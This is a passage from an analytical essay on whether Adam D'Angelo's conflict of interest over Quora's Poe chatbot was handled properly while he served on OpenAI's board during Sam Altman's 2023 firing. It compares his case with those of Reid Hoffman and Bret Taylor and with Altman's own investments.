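Altman had accepted D'Angelo as one of three members of the new board and had to work with him, which gave Altman's side a reason not to raise Poe. The same consideration may have shaped the lawsuit. OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy questioned Sutskever closely about Toner's connections to Anthropic, including Open Philanthropy, a funder with which Toner had been associated, and Holden Karnofsky, who had links to the funder and was married to Anthropic's Daniela Amodei. D'Angelo was then a director of OpenAI, and in the published parts of the transcript Eddy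 asked nothing similar about him and Quora. Musk's lawyers had no reason to raise Poe either. Musk accused Altman and Brockman of double-crossing him, in the words of The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *In a trial pitting him against Elon Musk* (2026), and it helped his case if the board had fired Altman for lying.

The New York Times's coverage is better evidence. It drew on more than 25 sources, including people on both sides, while tempers were still high. If D'Angelo had complained to other directors about the GPT Store, or argued for firing Altman because of it, one of those sources would probably have mentioned it. The Times reported neither, which makes it less likely that he campaigned openly on Poe's behalf. A bias that he kept to himself, or did not notice, would have left little for anyone to report.

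No testimony by D'Angelo seems to be public. Before the trial, the court unsealed parts of 2025 depositions by most of the main figures. techyes' *Highlights musk v altman openai* (2026) listed Altman, Sutskever, Brockman, Murati, Nadella, Toner and McCauley among them, but not D'Angelo.

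## Was the conflict of interest handled properly?

How D'Angelo and OpenAI handled his conflict of interest over Poe is a separate question from why he voted to fire Altman. A director can vote for honest reasons and still mishandle a conflict, for instance by sitting through a discussion he should have left.

### Disclosure, recusal and resignation

Disclosure means that a director tells the other directors about an outside interest, so that they can discount his advice accordingly. He keeps his vote and still learns everything discussed at meetings. If he recuses himself, he has no say on a particular matter, and under strict recusal he also leaves the room and does not receive the papers. If he resigns, he takes no part in any decision, and the board loses his experience.

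When Quora was only OpenAI's customer, recusal could work well for D'Angelo. The decisions that posed a conflict were few and easy to spot, namely prices, contract terms and early access to new models, and he could still be useful on everything else. Recusal became harder once Quora was selling chatbot subscriptions, because ChatGPT's features, price and release dates all mattered to Poe. ChatGPT was by then OpenAI's best-known product, so a director who left every discussion involving it would have missed a large part of the board's work.

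A director who recuses himself still knows what he has already learned. In an April 2023 Semafor interview, *Quora CEO Adam D’Angelo on Poe becoming the web browser for AI*, D'Angelo said that one attraction of joining OpenAI's board had been the chance to "keep tabs on the world of AI". Quora decided in early 2022 that the technology had become good enough to matter to its business, and began building Poe that August, about three months before ChatGPT came out. Nothing in the interview suggests that he used confidential information, and Quora could evaluate OpenAI's models as a paying customer. But he could learn OpenAI's plans while designing a product that they could help or hurt. He tried to keep the two roles separate in public. When the interviewer asked about AI safety, he said he was representing Quora, not OpenAI.

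Disclosure and recusal were probably enough until Poe opened to the public in early 2023. The case for D'Angelo's resignation then grew, and it became strong when OpenAI announced the GPT Store at DevDay. Loeber thinks he should have resigned earlier, when he began working on Poe.

### Altman's defence of D'Angelo

On 30 November 2023, thirteen days after the firing, Altman (2023) answered D'Angelo's critics on X. He wrote that D'Angelo had always been very clear with him and the board about the potential conflict and had done whatever he needed to do to manage it, including "recusing himself when appropriate" and offering to leave the board "if we ever thought it was necessary". Altman added that Quora was a large customer and that having a customer on the board had been helpful. He expected more conflicts to arise because OpenAI would deal with so many organisations. He said OpenAI planned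 to disclose them fully and let the board decide how to manage each one.

Altman's statement is the best evidence that D'Angelo behaved properly, because D'Angelo had just voted to fire him. Altman was in a position to know what D'Angelo had told the board about Poe before the crisis. If D'Angelo had hidden something, Altman would have had good reason to resent it, and he could have said nothing.

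Altman's circumstances make his statement somewhat less convincing. He was returning under a settlement that kept D'Angelo on the board, so he was writing about one of the three people who could now fire him. He was also being gracious to everyone that day, and in his next post he thanked Toner and McCauley for their contributions. He also held stakes in a great many startups, so a lenient policy of disclosing everything and leaving the rest to the board suited both him and D'Angelo.

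Altman's assurance that D'Angelo had been open about Poe is also awkward to rely on, because people who think the board fired Altman for dishonesty have the least reason to believe it. It should carry more weight with those who think the board wronged him, and they ought then to accept it.

In his post, Altman didn't name any matter D'Angelo had stepped back from, or say when D'Angelo had offered to leave or whether the board had discussed the offer. He also couldn't vouch from experience for D'Angelo's conduct in the weeks before the firing, because the other directors had kept him out of their talks. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, Sutskever explained that if Altman had found out about the talks, "he would just find a way to make them disappear".

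Gary Marcus, an academic and entrepreneur who writes a newsletter about AI, thought the post had "debunked" the Poe theory. He asked whether Altman would have backed D'Angelo, or D'Angelo would have kept his seat, if D'Angelo had no legitimate reason for his vote. Altman and Brockman also gave up their board seats as part of the deal for Altman's return, and Altman agreed to an investigation. Marcus doubted they would have accepted these terms if the board's complaints were baseless.

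Marcus's argument counts against the crudest version of the theory, that D'Angelo tried to wreck OpenAI to help Poe. If Altman had believed that, he would hardly have vouched for D'Angelo in public. But "debunked" is too strong, because Altman wrote about how D'Angelo had managed the conflict and did not discuss the reasons for his vote. D'Angelo's continued place on the board is weaker evidence. The old directors controlled the board until they agreed to leave, so Altman had to bargain with them and may have accepted D'Angelo as a concession. D'Angelo could also have had both legitimate and commercial reasons for firing Altman.

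### Why Hoffman left and D'Angelo stayed

OpenAI had already lost one director over a rival chatbot. Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, had also co-founded Inflection AI, which made a chatbot called Pi. In March 2023 he announced that he was leaving the board voluntarily to avoid the appearance of a conflict. But according to Semafor's *Reid Hoffman was privately unhappy about leaving OpenAI’s board* (2023), Altman had asked him to go and was "adamant" about it. Hoffman had played down his role at Inflection, telling people the company existed largely to help his co-founder, Mustafa Suleyman.

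D'Angelo had more at stake in Poe than Hoffman had in Pi. Semafor's reporter thought Hoffman should have stayed, because he did not run Inflection day to day and its failure would have made no real difference to his wealth or reputation, so he had little incentive to leak OpenAI's secrets or sabotage it. None of this was true of D'Angelo, who was rebuilding Quora around AI with a good deal of his own money. Poe had been open to all iPhone users for about a month when Hoffman left OpenAI's board. If Altman objected to directors with competing chatbots, he had the same grounds for objecting to D'Angelo.

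There are some defensible reasons for the difference. Quora bought OpenAI's models, whereas Inflection was training its own, so Inflection competed with OpenAI's research as well as its app. Hoffman was also a venture capitalist at Greylock, which had stakes in many other AI startups, so he would have had more to recuse himself from. In March 2023, Poe was a small app with no user-built bots. By November it overlapped much more with OpenAI's products, but the board had shrunk from nine members to six and Altman was trying to add people, so Altman may not have wanted to lose another director.

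OpenAI may also just have been casual about conflicts. Shivon Zilis, another director who left in 2023, had children with Elon Musk. According to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*, Brockman testified in 2026 that he first learned this from media reports but trusted her to manage any potential conflict. A board that let Zilis manage her own conflicts might well have let D'Angelo do the same, even while its chief executive pushed Hoffman out.

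Altman may have been more lenient with D'Angelo because they had known each other for a long time. If so, that leniency hurt him badly. D'Angelo voted to fire him, and Semafor suggested that Hoffman might have had enough stature to stop the firing.

### Should D'Angelo have sat out the vote?

It is unclear whether OpenAI told D'Angelo about GPTs before DevDay. It may not have, since ChatGPT's launch had caught the board by surprise and, in Fortune's summary of Toner's complaints, Altman had eroded the directors' trust by not sharing key decisions in advance. If D'Angelo heard about GPTs when the public did, he had nothing to recuse himself from beforehand. If OpenAI told him earlier, he should have stayed out of any discussion of the product and kept the news from his staff at Quora. Failing to do so would have been a serious breach even if Poe had no effect on his November vote.

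It is also unclear whether anyone proposed that he recuse himself from the decision on Altman. Recusal is easiest to justify when a board's decision directly involves the director's business, as with Quora's contract, and firing a chief executive is less directly connected. But Altman had just presented a rival to Poe, and a new chief executive might have treated that product differently, so D'Angelo should at least have raised the matter with the other three.

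Recusal would not have been neutral, because without D'Angelo's vote Altman would have kept his job. If D'Angelo had resigned instead, the board would have had five members, and Sutskever, Toner and McCauley would have had enough votes to fire Altman. A sudden resignation might have alerted Altman or given him a chance to fill the seat. Still, resigning earlier in 2023, as D'Angelo's critics thought he should have, would not obviously have protected Altman.

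A strict recusal rule would also have been hard to apply to D'Angelo alone. Sutskever owned equity in OpenAI, and Musk's lawyer asked him whether he had worried about losing it. Toner had just had a dispute with Altman in which her board seat was at risk. If everyone with a personal stake had withdrawn, McCauley might have had to decide by herself.

Asking an outside lawyer to check Sutskever's evidence and letting Altman respond to it would have been a better safeguard, because the decision would have depended less on any one director's impartiality. The directors did neither, according to Sutskever and WilmerHale. That failure left D'Angelo more open to suspicion than his decision to vote did. OpenAI's published summary of the WilmerHale review does not discuss recusal.

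### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI announced in March 2024 that it was strengthening its conflict-of-interest policy. It also adopted new governance guidelines, set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline and created more board committees. The announcement gave no details of the policy, and two years later Business Today's *Sam Altman's outside bets raise fresh conflict questions as OpenAI nears IPO* (2026), summarising a Wall Street Journal report, noted that details of the new safeguards had still not been made public. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the policy would have required anything more of D'Angelo in 2023.

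Taylor and Summers oversaw the WilmerHale review, so D'Angelo did not supervise an inquiry into his own vote, but he was still a director while it went on. In a Washington Post report, a person WilmerHale had interviewed said the firm offered no way to share information confidentially. Zvi Mowshowitz took this as a sign that nobody much wanted to find wrongdoing by Altman. The lack of confidentiality could equally have discouraged an employee from complaining about D'Angelo.

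D'Angelo stayed on when Altman and three new directors joined the board that month. Mowshowitz, who thought the newcomers knew little about AI, suggested that D'Angelo might be the closest thing left to a check on Altman's technical claims, which was a reason to keep him despite Poe. OpenAI formed a Safety and Security Committee in the spring, as ETCentric's *OpenAI Is Working on New Frontier Model to Succeed GPT-4* reported, and D'Angelo was one of its first members. Safety oversight suits a conflicted director fairly well because it affects Quora's business less often than product strategy does. But a committee that can delay a model's release can still affect Poe.

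Months after the GPT Store opened, D'Angelo told TechCrunch that he saw more potential for collaboration than competition with OpenAI, and that Quora was still a "big customer", according to Best of AI's summary of the interview, *Quora CEO Adam D’Angelo talks about AI chatbot platform Poe*. He had an obvious interest in describing the relationship that way.

Bret Taylor, the new chair, soon had a similar conflict. In February 2024 he launched Sierra, a startup with $110 million in funding that builds customer-service chatbots for businesses. Sierra, like Quora, was an OpenAI customer. Taylor told Robison (2024, *OpenAI Chair Bret Taylor says he’ll recuse himself*) that he did not see Sierra as a direct competitor and that his job at OpenAI was governance, not daily operations. He promised to recuse himself "whenever there is a potential for overlap".

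Taylor made his promise publicly on the day of the launch, while Altman vouched for D'Angelo's recusals only after a crisis. But Taylor did not say who would decide what counted as overlap, and the overlap can change. In March 2026 Fidji Simo, by then OpenAI's top product executive, urged staff to focus on products for professional and enterprise users. Sierra also sells to businesses, so Taylor may now have more to stay out of than he did in 2024, much as D'Angelo had more to stay out of once OpenAI announced GPTs.

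### Altman's own investments

Some of the directors who fired Altman had complained about his conflicts of interest. According to Business Today, they felt they could not assess how he might gain personally from deals he was making for OpenAI without proper disclosure. His undisclosed ownership of the Startup Fund bothered Toner partly because he "constantly was claiming to be an independent board member", as *Helen Toner ex-OpenAI board member We learned about ChatGPT* quotes her. Marcus pointed to a WIRED report that OpenAI had agreed to buy $51 million of chips from Rain, in which Altman had a stake. He also objected that Altman had told the Senate he had no equity in OpenAI without mentioning his indirect stake through Y Combinator, a stake OpenAI described as small.

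D'Angelo could join in these complaints without hypocrisy if Altman's post was accurate. The directors objected that Altman had not told them enough about his interests, and by Altman's account D'Angelo had been open about his own.

Altman's investments became a more pressing issue as OpenAI grew. He proposed that OpenAI put roughly $500 million into Helion, a nuclear fusion company in which he had been a shareholder since 2014 and which made up a significant part of his wealth. The deal would have valued Helion at about $35 billion, more than six times its previous valuation. Altman took no part in the formal decision, but he pushed for the investment. Some employees avoided the internal channel for discussing it because they feared their messages might become evidence in court. OpenAI declined to invest but signed an agreement giving it the right to buy power from Helion, and Helion then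 cited the agreement to prospective investors. Altman also approached the rocket maker Stoke Space about a takeover by OpenAI, although his husband had invested in it through their family office.

The Helion episode shows that a formal recusal can achieve little when the recused person is free to lobby everyone else. Altman had far more influence over OpenAI's staff than D'Angelo did. But an outside director can also share his views before he leaves the room, and Altman's assurance that D'Angelo recused himself "when appropriate" does not rule that out.
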